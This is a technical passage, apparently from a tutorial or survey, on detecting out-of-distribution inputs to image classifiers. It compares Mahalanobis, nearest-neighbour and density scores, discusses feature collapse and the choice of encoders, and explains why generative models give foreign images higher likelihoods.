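Dividing each feature vector by its length can matter more than the choice between scores. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) traced many failures of the Mahalanobis score to these lengths. If the features of a class were Gaussian in a thousand dimensions, their lengths would be nearly equal. In many networks, the lengths vary widely within and between classes, so a single covariance matrix for all classes fits poorly. Inputs with short feature vectors also get low distance scores whether or not they resemble the training data, so a plain black image, which activates the network only weakly, can be mistaken for a familiar input.

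Müller and Hein normalised the vectors before computing the means, the matrix and the distances. They tested 44 ImageNet classifiers against five foreign datasets. Average FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9% for the Mahalanobis score and from 41.8% to 38.9% for the relative version. The nearest-neighbour score averaged 48.9%. Normalising made the Mahalanobis score worse for only three networks, two of which were vision transformers whose feature lengths were already regular. In a separate test with 17 kinds of artificial noise image, the plain score on one network missed more than a tenth of the images for ten of the kinds, and the normalised score did so for none.

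These results cast doubt on Sun and colleagues' 2022 explanation of why nearest neighbours beat the Mahalanobis score. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, they reported an FPR95 of 87.4% for the Mahalanobis score and 54.7% for nearest neighbours, and they credited the difference to dropping the Gaussian assumption. But without normalised features, their own method's FPR95 was 61 points worse. On one of Müller and Hein's networks, a ResNet-50 with a contrastive training method, the plain Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 of 95.5%, nearest neighbours 47.0% and the normalised Mahalanobis score 44.5%. At least on that network, nearly all of the nearest-neighbour advantage came from normalisation.

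### Choosing a layer

Lee and colleagues computed a distance at every layer and combined the results in a weighted sum. With CIFAR-10 as training data and house numbers as foreign data, this lowered FPR95 from 45.5% to 8.6%. But they fitted the weights on examples of the foreign dataset. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) points out that weights fitted this way can end up recognising one particular dataset, and that testing on other images from the same dataset will not reveal the mistake. Lee and colleagues also reported that weights tuned without foreign data worked as well. In Yahiaoui and colleagues' comparison on four training sets, however, the multi-layer version had a lower AUROC than the last layer alone in seven of eight tests and tied in the other.

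Earlier layers can still help with far data. When Yahiaoui and colleagues added the last three convolutional layers to their boxes on CIFAR-100, AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.90 on far data and fell from 0.80 to 0.77 on near data. Earlier layers respond to colours, edges and textures, which near data share with the training set.

### Covariance from few examples

A covariance matrix for *d* features is invertible only if the data vary in all *d* directions. With ResNet-50's features, a separate matrix for each class would need at least 2,049 examples per class, about twice as many as ImageNet has. Pooling the classes solves this for ImageNet but not for small datasets. Ten classes of 50 examples provide at most 490 independent deviations, too few even for ResNet-18's 512 features.

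Even when the covariance matrix can be inverted, directions with very little variance can inflate the score. If the variance in some direction is only 0.0001, a stray deviation of 0.05 adds 25. *ReMaD* (Bolluyt and Comaniciu, 2026) addresses this problem in large pretrained image models used on new tasks without fine-tuning, where a narrow task leaves many of the model's features almost unused. It keeps only the directions of highest variance, enough to account for 99% of the total, or 95% when the variance has a long tail. In tests with three models and four training sets, this gave a higher AUROC than both the ordinary distance and the full Mahalanobis distance in 22 of 24 comparisons. The clearest case was ImageNet with far out-of-distribution data, where the AUROC was 0.78 for the ordinary distance, 0.83 for the full Mahalanobis distance and 0.91 for the reduced one.

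Discarding low-variance directions is risky, though, because a direction may contain noise or the only trace of an unfamiliar input, and the training data alone can't show which. A score called ViM does nearly the reverse, treating the part of a feature vector outside the training data's main directions as evidence that the input is unfamiliar. In Müller and Hein's tests, ViM was the strongest method outside the Mahalanobis family.

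### Results on near and far data

In *MahaVar*, Kim and Yoon (2026) compared 17 scores on ImageNet, using one convolutional network and two transformers. Their own score combines the normalised Mahalanobis distance with a measure of how much an input's distances to the class means vary. A familiar input tends to be close to one class mean and far from the others, so its distances vary more than those of a foreign input. The table averages their results over the three networks, with two near and three far datasets. The softmax baseline treats an input as foreign when the network's highest class probability is low.

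| Score | Near AUROC | Near FPR95 | Far AUROC | Far FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 0.75 | 78% | 0.85 | 58% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.71 | 79% | 0.86 | 52% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.74 | 82% | 0.90 | 50% |
| ViM | 0.76 | 77% | 0.92 | 40% |
| Mahalanobis, normalised | 0.79 | 70% | 0.94 | 32% |
| MahaVar | 0.80 | 67% | 0.94 | 30% |

The plain Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores need more computation than the softmax baseline but don't beat it on out-of-distribution images that resemble the training data. Even the best score accepts two in three of these images as in-distribution.

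Yahiaoui and colleagues compared distance scores on four training sets, using only ResNets. Each cell gives the AUROC on near data, then on far data. The last row is the version of their box score that counts violations and averages over classes.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 200 classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.84 / 0.90 | 0.59 / 0.69 | 0.62 / 0.75 | 0.55 / 0.74 |
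| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.90 / 0.92 | 0.80 / 0.83 | 0.83 / 0.88 | 0.77 / 0.86 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.91 / 0.93 | 0.80 / 0.82 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.71 / 0.90 |
| Graded boxes | 0.91 / 0.95 | 0.80 / 0.89 | 0.84 / 0.95 | 0.79 / 0.95 |

On both versions of ImageNet, the relative score does better than nearest neighbours on near data and worse on far data, as expected of a score that ignores directions the classes share. The boxes do well, but the table has no normalised Mahalanobis score for comparison. The choice of network also matters a great deal. When Yahiaoui and colleagues replaced ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, the plain Mahalanobis score rose from 0.74 to 0.93 on far data and from 0.55 to 0.79 on near data, ahead of nearest neighbours on both.

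### No score wins everywhere

*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) compared nearly 40 methods and found that none was best on every dataset, which is still true. In Kim and Yoon's tests, nearest neighbours had the highest AUROC on CIFAR-10, while MahaVar led on CIFAR-100 and on the ImageNet average. On ResNet-50 alone, the best scores came from methods that rescale or prune the network's activations, such as SCALE and ASH. On one of the transformers, SCALE's AUROC fell to 0.64 and ASH's to 0.23, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 3.1 million images, reports a different top three that includes ViM but not nearest neighbours.

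Most of these comparisons come from people proposing their own score, and tuning can favour that score. Kim and Yoon, for example, chose the weight of their second signal using validation images from one of the foreign datasets they also tested on. The normalised Mahalanobis score has no such weight to tune. It also has support from *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), which proposes a benchmark rather than a detector. In its tests, a score from the Mahalanobis family was the best of 21 detectors, or within 2.3 points of the best, on every network. The normalised score is therefore a sensible first choice for image classifiers, especially transformers.

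But the same benchmark, which takes its foreign images from ImageNet's validation set, also shows that a detector can rank inputs well and still not be usable as an alarm. The lowest FPR95 of any detector on any network was 64.4%. One network averaged an FPR95 of 21.2% on other foreign datasets, with the best detector for each, but 65.0% on this one.

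## Choose the features in which distance is measured

A distance score can use only the information in the features. If a network computes the same features for an out-of-distribution input as for a training image, both get the same score, whatever formula the detector uses.

### What a classifier leaves out

Training a classifier rewards only features that separate the known classes. For example, a network can tell cats from trucks by fur and soft outlines, and training does not require it to encode what distinguishes a cat from a dog. A photograph of a dog may then produce almost the same features as one of a cat, so that the classifier labels it a cat and the detector fails to flag it.

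A network can map foreign and in-distribution inputs to the same place in feature space, which van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) call feature collapse in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*. They trained a network to separate two round clouds of points on a plane and then fed it a grid of unrelated points. The network mapped the plane almost onto a single line, and a point from an empty area landed on top of one of the clouds.

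No score computed from the features can recover information that the network has discarded. For example, if two classes have means (0, 0) and (4, 0) and the network keeps only the first coordinate, an out-of-distribution input at (0, 50) gets the feature 0, the same as the first class mean.

Feature collapse does less harm under covariate shift than when an input belongs to a new class. A classifier's last layer computes its answer from the penultimate features alone, so if fog leaves those features unchanged, the answer doesn't change either. An answer that was right in clear weather is still right, and failing to flag the input does no harm. When the input belongs to a new class, the answer is certainly wrong, and the detector can't use the collapsed features to distinguish the input from familiar ones.

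### How much error the features make unavoidable

Li, Lu and colleagues (*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, 2025) measured how much of a detector's error comes from its features. They used four ImageNet classifiers, two ResNets and two vision transformers, and three foreign datasets: photographs of textures, photographs of plants and animals, and ImageNet-OOD, whose classes don't overlap with ImageNet's 1,000. For each pairing of classifier and dataset, they trained a linear classifier, the "oracle", on labelled features of both familiar and foreign images, and tested it on held-out features.

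No real detector has such labels. Li and colleagues therefore call the oracle a proxy for the best possible detector, and treat its shortfall, 1 minus its AUROC, as error that no feature-based detector can avoid. On the harder datasets, even the oracle could not separate the two groups cleanly. This limit is approximate because the oracle is a linear classifier, which can only draw a flat boundary, while Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores draw curved ones.

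Ren and colleagues found that even when the features contain the necessary information, uninformative directions can obscure it. To measure how much this hurts detection, Li and colleagues computed principal components, the directions of greatest variance, from the familiar and foreign features together. They kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the highest Mahalanobis AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, and on the vision transformers it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

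An operator couldn't copy this procedure, because it uses the foreign data both to compute the directions and to choose how many to keep. The best directions also differ between foreign datasets. On the smaller transformer, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD raised AUROC on that dataset but lowered it on the other two. The relative Mahalanobis score and ViM use only the training data, but on the transformers they detected ImageNet-OOD little better than the plain Mahalanobis score did, and sometimes worse.

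A smaller experiment shows feature collapse in a real classifier. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to 95% accuracy on three CIFAR-10 classes: aeroplanes, cats and trucks. When they tested it on dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. This is an unusually hard case, because a network with only three classes has to encode fewer distinctions than one with more.

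Larger models and more training data help, but slowly. Li and colleagues compared twelve models, up to the largest version of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on a huge collection of unlabelled images. Even that version of DINOv2 left more than 5% unavoidable error on ImageNet-OOD. For every model, the best of six common scores performed worse than the oracle on that dataset.

They conclude that these detectors test for the wrong thing, because a distance score measures whether an input's features are unusual, not whether the input came from another source. The difference matters most for near data, as in the dog example, since far data often has unusual features as well as a different source. Their results also suggest that someone who knows roughly which shifts to expect may gain more by choosing features suited to those shifts than by refining the distance formula.

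### Using a separate encoder

An engineer can also run the deployed model's training images through a separate pretrained network, called an encoder, and measure distances between the encoder's features. Common choices are DINOv2 and CLIP, which was trained to match images with their captions. This requires a second network at run time, but no access to the deployed model's inner layers, which a supplier may not share.

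In *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bhuyan (2026) compared several sets of features with CIFAR-10 as the training data. The table gives AUROC for photographs of house numbers, for the new classes of CIFAR-100, and for CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog.

| Features | Score | House numbers | New classes | Corrupted images |
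|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 classifier trained on CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis | 0.957 | 0.830 | 0.981 |
| Pretrained ResNet-50 | Nearest neighbour | 0.970 | 0.775 | 0.936 |
| CLIP | Nearest neighbour | 0.930 | 0.911 | 0.921 |
| DINOv2 | Nearest neighbour | 0.978 | 0.976 | 0.867 |

DINOv2 is the best of the four encoders at detecting new classes and the worst at detecting corrupted images. Its training makes its features largely insensitive to corruption, which helps with recognising objects but also places a blurred photograph close to sharp ones. At the usual 95% threshold, the nearest-neighbour score accepted 75% of the corrupted images with DINOv2 features, compared with 40% with those of the pretrained ResNet-50. When Bhuyan replaced nearest neighbours with a density score, AUROC on corrupted images fell to 0.57 for DINOv2 and rose to 0.98 for the ResNet-50. The encoder therefore removes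 some of the evidence of a shift, and the choice of score affects how much of the remaining evidence the detector can use.

DINOv2 also detects new classes well when the distinctions are finer. On one subset tested in *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), a nearest-neighbour score on DINOv2 features had an FPR95 of 17%, compared with 30% for a detector based on CLIP. But DINOv2 performed poorly on certain categories in the same study, possibly because they were rare in its training data.

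### Encoders as monitors for driving

*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) tested separate encoders on street scenes. The deployed model, trained on the Cityscapes set of street photographs, was a segmentation network, which labels every pixel of an image. The foreign images contained real debris on the road, artificially inserted objects, artificial fog or artificial rain. Grounding DINO, in the last row, is an object detector that takes text prompts. A normalising flow is a neural network that estimates probability density.

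| Features | Score | Debris | Inserted objects | Fog | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed network | Nearest neighbour | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | Gaussian mixture | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| CLIP's ResNet-50 | Gaussian mixture | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Grounding DINO | Normalising flow | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first row may understate how well the deployed network's own features work. Keser and colleagues never paired them with a Gaussian mixture or a flow, so the comparison changes both the features and the score. GradNorm, a score based on the same network's gradients, reached 0.98 on fog and 0.99 on rain, so the network did respond strongly to both. The second and third rows are a fairer comparison because they use the same score and the same type of network. In those rows, CLIP's broader training helped with objects but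 hurt with weather.

DINOv2 again had trouble with changes in appearance. With a Gaussian mixture, its largest version accepted 73% of images with dense fog and 88% of those with lens flare at the 95% threshold. One of CLIP's larger ResNets accepted 26% and 62%. Even Grounding DINO with a flow, which caught every image with artificial raindrops on the lens, accepted about a third of photographs taken in real rain.

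### The encoder and the model can disagree

A separate encoder's features respond to some changes in the input that don't affect the deployed model, and may barely respond to others that make the model fail. For example, sensor noise could ruin a small classifier's accuracy while hardly altering the DINOv2 features. An unfamiliar style of building may move an image's features far from those of the training data, although the deployed model still finds the road.

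Keser and colleagues checked how far the two agree by applying the Cityscapes models to street scenes from India. They used Grounding DINO to rank the images by familiarity and kept the most familiar quarter. On these, one segmentation network's mean overlap with the correct labels was 49.4%, compared with 43.6% on the full set. The encoder's score therefore contains some information about the model's errors. But a threshold on the same score, set to accept 95% of Cityscapes images, would have rejected essentially all of the Indian ones, including those the model handled comparatively well.

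The deployed model's own features are more closely tied to its answers but are vulnerable to feature collapse, so it can make sense to use both kinds of features, or several encoders with different weaknesses. Bhuyan converted density scores from CLIP, DINOv2 and a ResNet-50 to a common scale and used the most anomalous of the three. This combination reached an AUROC of at least 0.94 on all three tests in the first table, which no single set of features there did. Removing DINOv2 lowered AUROC on new classes by 0.11, and removing the ResNet-50 lowered it on corrupted images by 0.13.

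Combining detectors can increase false alarms. If three independent detectors each raise a false alarm on 5% of ordinary inputs, at least one will do so on about 14% (1 − 0.95³). Bhuyan avoids this by setting the threshold on the combined score. A combination can also do worse than its best member. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, the combination scored 0.81 on house numbers, while CLIP alone scored 0.90.

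### Choosing a layer

Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, measured the Mahalanobis distance after every operation in a ResNet-18 trained on chest X-rays that showed no pacemakers or other devices. The AUROC for detecting scans with pacemakers was 0.57 at the last hidden layer and 0.75 at the best layer. For a network trained only on men's scans and tested on women's, the corresponding figures were 0.56 and 0.72, and the best layer was not the same as for pacemakers. Artificial grey squares were easiest to detect in even earlier layers.

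Finding the best layer this way requires examples of the foreign scans. Adding up the distances from all layers except the last was simpler and gave 0.71 for pacemakers. Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend separate detectors at several depths, although they also used the foreign scans to tune the thresholds for their combined version.

In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) found that the final layer was the most reliable single layer in seven kinds of pretrained encoder. This may differ from the X-ray result because of their score, which measures how confidently an encoder assigns an image to a known class. They computed it at earlier layers with components designed for the last, which puts the earlier layers at a disadvantage. Averaging the scores of three to six layers usually improved detection. They chose the layers without foreign data, by picking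 the combination whose scores on familiar images were most concentrated. For one version of CLIP, averaging lowered the mean FPR95 across four foreign datasets from 42% to 31%, but raised FPR95 on one of them from 37% to 46%.

Early layers are a natural place to look for covariate shift. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) supports this, but reports that the most responsive layer varies with the shift. However, *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) found that, in face photographs, intermediate layers responded less than the penultimate layer to changes affecting under-represented groups.

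### What training does to the features

Engineers who train the model themselves can try to prevent collapse. Van Amersfoort and colleagues constrain the network so that distances between features roughly follow distances between inputs:

*L₁* ‖*x* − *x′*‖ ≤ ‖*φ(x)* − *φ(x′)*‖ ≤ *L₂* ‖*x* − *x′*‖

The lower limit stops the network from mapping distant inputs to the same place. In practice, it comes from residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The upper limit, set by capping the size of the weights, stops small changes in the input from causing large jumps. With CIFAR-10 as training data and house numbers as foreign data, one method's AUROC was 0.498 without the constraint and 0.959 with it. A similar method's AUROC was 0.876 without it and 0.958 with it. The unconstrained versions also used an older type of network, which may explain some of the difference.

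*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that residual connections provide most of the protection against feature collapse. Also training the network to reconstruct its input, as a way to preserve information, did not prevent collapse.

Making each class more compact can also worsen detection. Center loss is an extra training term that pulls the features of each class towards their mean. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without it. Average AUROC on three foreign datasets was 0.937 with center loss and 0.948 without, while accuracy was slightly higher with it. The AUROC difference is weak evidence, because the comparison used a single random seed and repeated runs with center loss had a standard deviation of 0.0085. However, the run without center loss did beat all five runs with it. In the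 same study, adding features from an early layer to those from the last raised AUROC from 0.927 to 0.937, also on one seed.

Another approach is to train the network to be uncertain about foreign examples. Li and colleagues found that this improved detection on most of their new-content datasets but cut accuracy under covariate shift by more than 10%. Adding an explicit "foreign" class detects a narrower range of new content. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the foreign examples. It then recognised bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups.

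Scores need to be compared again after any change to the training. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), a study of 56 ImageNet networks, warns that detectors' default settings usually suit a plain training recipe.

### A procedure for choosing

An engineer can do most of the selection with familiar data:

1. **Imitate the expected shifts.** For covariate shift, apply realistic fog, blur or noise to held-out images. For semantic shift, withhold one known class at a time. When testing the deployed model's own features, retrain the model without that class, or its features will already encode it.
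2. **Collect candidates.** Include several layers of the deployed model and at least one separate encoder. For new content, DINOv2's final layer is a good starting point; for weather and camera faults, try a ResNet or the deployed model's earlier layers.
3. **Compare them with the same score.** Fit it to each candidate, normalise the features in the same way, and record AUROC for each imitated shift along with the deployed model's accuracy.
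4. **Combine candidates only if they differ.** Bhuyan suggests adding an encoder when the rank correlation between its scores and those of each encoder already chosen is below 0.5.
5. **Keep one real foreign dataset for the end.** Check that the encoder's own training data didn't include it, since this can make detection look easier than it will be in service.

Bhuyan's experiments support the corruption test in step 1. Ranking six detectors by how far their density scores dropped under artificial blur and noise gave the same order as ranking them by AUROC on corrupted images. But the six detectors came from only three encoders, and the corrupted images also included blur and noise. For other conditions, such as rain or a failing sensor, the artificial corruption should resemble what is likely to affect the camera in use.

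If some real foreign examples are available, comparing their density scores with those of familiar inputs is a quick way to check for collapse. As *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) points out, if the two sets of scores don't overlap, none of those foreign inputs can have collapsed onto familiar ones. If they do overlap, collapse is only one possible cause, because inputs with different features can have the same score. A linear classifier like Li and colleagues' oracle can then help to find the cause, if there are enough examples to hold some out for testing.

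| Sign of a bad choice | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| A linear classifier can't separate foreign from familiar features | The features lack the difference | Another encoder or layer |
| A linear classifier separates them, but the distance score doesn't | Uninformative directions dominate | Normalisation or another score |
| A withheld class lands among the examples of one known class | Feature collapse | A separate encoder |
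| Corruption lowers the model's accuracy but barely changes the score | Corruption-invariant features | The model's own features or an earlier layer |
| Corruption raises the score but not the model's error rate | Features more sensitive than the model | A later layer of the deployed model |

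## Score an input by its likelihood, and why foreign data can score higher

A density score flags an input when a probability model *p(x)* of the training data gives it a low density, or likelihood. A neural network trained on that data has probably seen too few examples near such an input to make a reliable prediction. Christopher Bishop proposed this safeguard for neural networks in 1994. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2021) describe choosing a threshold *λ* so that most of the training distribution's probability, for example 95%, lies where *p(x)* > *λ*, and treating everything else as an outlier.

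Kernel density estimation can estimate *p(x)* when the input is a few measured conditions, such as speed and altitude. Images have thousands of values, and scoring them by likelihood only began to look practical with deep generative models, which are neural networks that learn the distribution of their training data. But in 2018 researchers found that these models can give foreign images a higher likelihood than the images they were trained on.

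### How a flow computes a likelihood

A normalising flow can compute the density of an input exactly. It is an invertible network *f* that turns an image *x* into an equally long list of numbers, *z* = *f(x)*. Training shapes *f* so that the *z* of the training images resemble draws from a standard Gaussian. The density of an image then follows from the change-of-variables formula:

log *p(x)* = log *p_z(f(x))* + log |det ∂*f*/∂*x*|

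The first term is the Gaussian's log density at *z*. The second, the volume term, measures how much *f* stretches the space around *x*. If *f* stretches a small neighbourhood of *x* a lot, that neighbourhood covers more of the Gaussian, so the density at *x* is higher.

Many flows are built from coupling layers. Each layer leaves half of its inputs unchanged and uses them to compute a scale and a shift for the other half, which makes both the inverse and the determinant easy to compute. Glow, a widely used flow from 2018, stacks many of these layers.

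Researchers usually report likelihood in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ *p(x)* divided by the number of values in the input. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. Bits per dimension is roughly how many bits per value a compression program built on the model would need, and fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

### House numbers score higher than the training data

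In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained one Glow model on CIFAR-10 and another on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They measured the likelihood of images from other datasets, expecting it to be lower. The table gives the average bits per dimension.

| Training set | Its training images | Its test images | Foreign images |
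|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

The house numbers need 1.075 fewer bits per dimension than CIFAR-10's test images. Over 3,072 dimensions, that is about 3,300 bits per image, so the average house number has a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of the average test image. The whole distribution of house-number likelihoods is shifted upwards, so a few odd images don't explain the gap. This Glow also produced good samples, and its 3.46 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 was close to the larger original's 3.35, so poor training doesn't explain the gap either.

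The same thing happened with other datasets. A Glow trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, also gave house numbers a higher likelihood than faces. One trained on ImageNet gave a much higher likelihood to house numbers, and a slightly higher one to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, than to ImageNet's own images. Nalisnick and colleagues also tested two other kinds of generative model on the original pairs: a PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it, and a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses an image and reconstructs it. Both also gave the foreign images higher likelihoods.

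The effect disappears when the training and test datasets are swapped. A Glow trained on house numbers gives CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood, as Bishop's plan requires, and one trained on digits gives clothing a lower likelihood. The CIFAR-10 model assigns a plain grey image 0.589 bits per dimension and random noise 15.773, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

### Looking for the cause inside the flow

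Nalisnick and colleagues first separated the two terms of the formula. Images of house numbers had a slightly lower density than CIFAR-10 images under the Gaussian, as they should, but a much higher volume term. To test whether the volume term caused their higher likelihood, the researchers built a version of Glow whose coupling layers shift their inputs without scaling them. This makes the volume term the same for every image, but house numbers still had the higher likelihood.

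Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows barely changed the gap. Stopping training early wouldn't have helped either, because house numbers had the higher likelihood throughout.

They then approximated the gap mathematically. If the training source *P* and the foreign source *Q* have the same mean, a second-order expansion around it gives

E_Q[log *p(x)*] − E_P[log *p(x)*] ≈ ½ Tr( *H* (Σ_Q − Σ_P) )

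Here E_Q and E_P are averages over the two sources, Σ_Q and Σ_P are their covariance matrices, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of log *p* at the mean. A Gaussian's log density curves downwards in every direction, so the result is positive when the foreign data vary less than the training data. For the constant-volume Glow, with house numbers as the foreign data, it becomes

(12.3 *α*₁² + 6.5 *α*₂² + 14.5 *α*₃²) / 2*σ*²

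The three numbers are how much CIFAR-10's total pixel variance exceeds that of house numbers in each colour channel. The *α* values depend on the network's weights, and *σ*² is the variance of the Gaussian. Squares can't be negative, so this approximation predicts a higher likelihood for house numbers whatever the weights are. This is consistent with the failure of both the ensemble and early stopping.

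Images of house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images and vary less around them. Nalisnick and colleagues also tested the theory's prediction that moving every pixel towards mid-grey should raise an image's likelihood, because it shrinks the image's variance. The likelihood rose for both datasets.

However, the approximation is accurate only near the mean, and the simple formula covers only the constant-volume flow. It also doesn't show whether a better model would behave differently.

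### High density is not high probability

A year later, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) suggested that Bishop's plan itself was wrong for high-dimensional data. A region's probability is its density multiplied by its volume, and in high dimensions the volume can matter far more than the density.

A standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the centre, where it is *e*¹⁵³⁶, or about 10⁶⁶⁷, times as high as at a distance of √3072 ≈ 55.4. Yet almost every sample lies between 53 and 58 from the centre, because there is so little volume closer in. If the Gaussian is a model of images and its centre represents a plain grey image, that image has the highest density, but the model will practically never produce anything like it.

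The thin shell at a distance of about 55.4 is the Gaussian's typical set. In general, the typical set contains the inputs whose log density is close to the average for that distribution:

| −log *p(x)* − *H*[*p*] | ≤ *ε*

where *H*[*p*], the entropy, is the average of −log *p* over samples from *p*, and *ε* is a small tolerance. For a sequence of inputs, the average of their −log *p* values takes the place of −log *p(x)*. On this account, house numbers have a high density under the CIFAR-10 model but fall outside its typical set. This would explain why samples from the model never look like house numbers.

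### Simple images need fewer bits

Another explanation starts from how compressible the images are. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, build on a formula that Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem published in 2022. For a model *p*,

E_P[log *p*] − E_Q[log *p*] = KL(*Q*‖*p*) − KL(*P*‖*p*) + *H*(*Q*) − *H*(*P*)

Likelihood can detect foreign data only if the left side is positive. The entropy *H*(*Q*) is the number of bits a perfect model of the foreign source would need, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(*Q*‖*p*) is the number of extra bits needed because *p* models a different source. If foreign images are much simpler than the training images, *H*(*Q*) − *H*(*P*) is a large negative number and can outweigh those extra bits.

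Nalisnick and colleagues' 2018 figures allow a rough estimate of both parts. A Glow model trained on house numbers uses 2.057 bits per dimension to encode them. If we take this as their entropy, the CIFAR-10 model uses only 0.332 bits per dimension more than necessary on house numbers, or about 1,000 bits per image. But a CIFAR-10 image takes about 4,300 bits more than a house number even when each is encoded by a model trained on its own dataset. Subtracting the 1,000 bits from the 4,300 gives the 3,300-bit advantage found above.

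Kim and Yoon tested the role of entropy by adding random noise to the house numbers. AUROC rose close to 1 for Glows trained on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA once the noise's standard deviation passed about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than three of the 256 brightness levels. The noise hardly changes how a house number looks to a person, but it takes many bits to encode.

A flow trained on CIFAR-10 needs few bits to encode images of house numbers, even though its training data contained none. Li and colleagues argue that this happens because flows tend to learn correlations between nearby pixels more than the content of the image. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours in any photograph, so what a flow learns from animals and vehicles also helps it predict pixels in images of house numbers, whose smooth surfaces are even easier to predict.

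Low-dimensional data can produce high densities for a related reason. Suppose a model of points on a plane puts 99% of its probability in a round Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and 1% in a thin one with standard deviations of 1 and 0.001. The density at the centre of the round Gaussian is about 0.16. The thin one alone contributes a density of about 1.6 at its own centre, which is ten times as high even though it holds only 1% of the probability. Simple images may occupy similarly thin regions, since they vary in fewer ways.

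### Errors that training barely penalises

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reject the typical-set explanation when it is applied to the true distribution of the data. A house number could have a high density under that distribution only if the source of CIFAR-10 images could produce one. They consider this implausible, because nobody would ever expect to draw a house number from a source of animals and vehicles. If the two supports don't overlap, the true density of a house number is zero, so a perfect model would detect every one and the high likelihoods must be estimation errors.

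They also point out that if the supports overlap, no detector could separate the two sources perfectly, and a wrong model could detect foreign inputs better than a perfect one. For example, a model with density proportional to *p(x)*/*q(x)*, where *p* is the density of the training data and *q* is that of the foreign source, would rank inputs as well as possible while misrepresenting the training data.

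An estimation error that barely affects the training loss can still give house numbers a higher likelihood. Suppose a model is perfect on CIFAR-10 except that it reserves 0.1% of its probability for house numbers. This raises its loss by only 0.0014 bits per CIFAR-10 image, out of more than 10,000. Using the Glow figures as stand-ins, the model would need about 10,600 bits for a typical CIFAR-10 image and 6,300 for a house number, including the 10 extra bits for the small share. House numbers would therefore score higher by about 4,300 bits. They would still score higher if their share were 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, too small for anyone to ever see the model generate one. Training rewards only the likelihood of training images, so removing such an error would barely improve the training loss.

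The form of the model can also cause misfits. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives a one-dimensional example in which a single Gaussian, fitted to data with more than one peak, has its highest density at 0, where there is almost no data. Developers choose between models by their likelihood on held-out training data, which doesn't test the models on other kinds of input.

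### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh argue that even a perfect model would offer no guarantee, because density depends on how someone chose to represent the data. If an invertible function *f* changes the representation, the density becomes

*p*_new(*f(x)*) = *p(x)* / |det ∂*f*/∂*x*|

Suppose a pixel's brightness ranges from 0 to 1, with a density of 2 at brightness 0.01 and 0.5 at brightness 0.81, so the darker value looks more normal. If we instead store the square root of the brightness, as many cameras roughly do, the densities become 0.4 and 0.9. The brighter value now looks more normal, although the scene and the information in the image are the same.

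Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of coordinates can produce almost any density ranking of the inputs. One such change makes the density equal everywhere, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can tell inputs apart. Another swaps the densities of a normal input and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

The most concrete example is an image made of random pixels, mostly shades of black with a few in white. A person would call the white pixels the outliers, but both groups have a density of about 0.001 because the white values fill a much smaller region of colour space. A particular dark grey has a density of 0.0001, so a perfect density model would flag only that grey.

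### Where the explanations conflict

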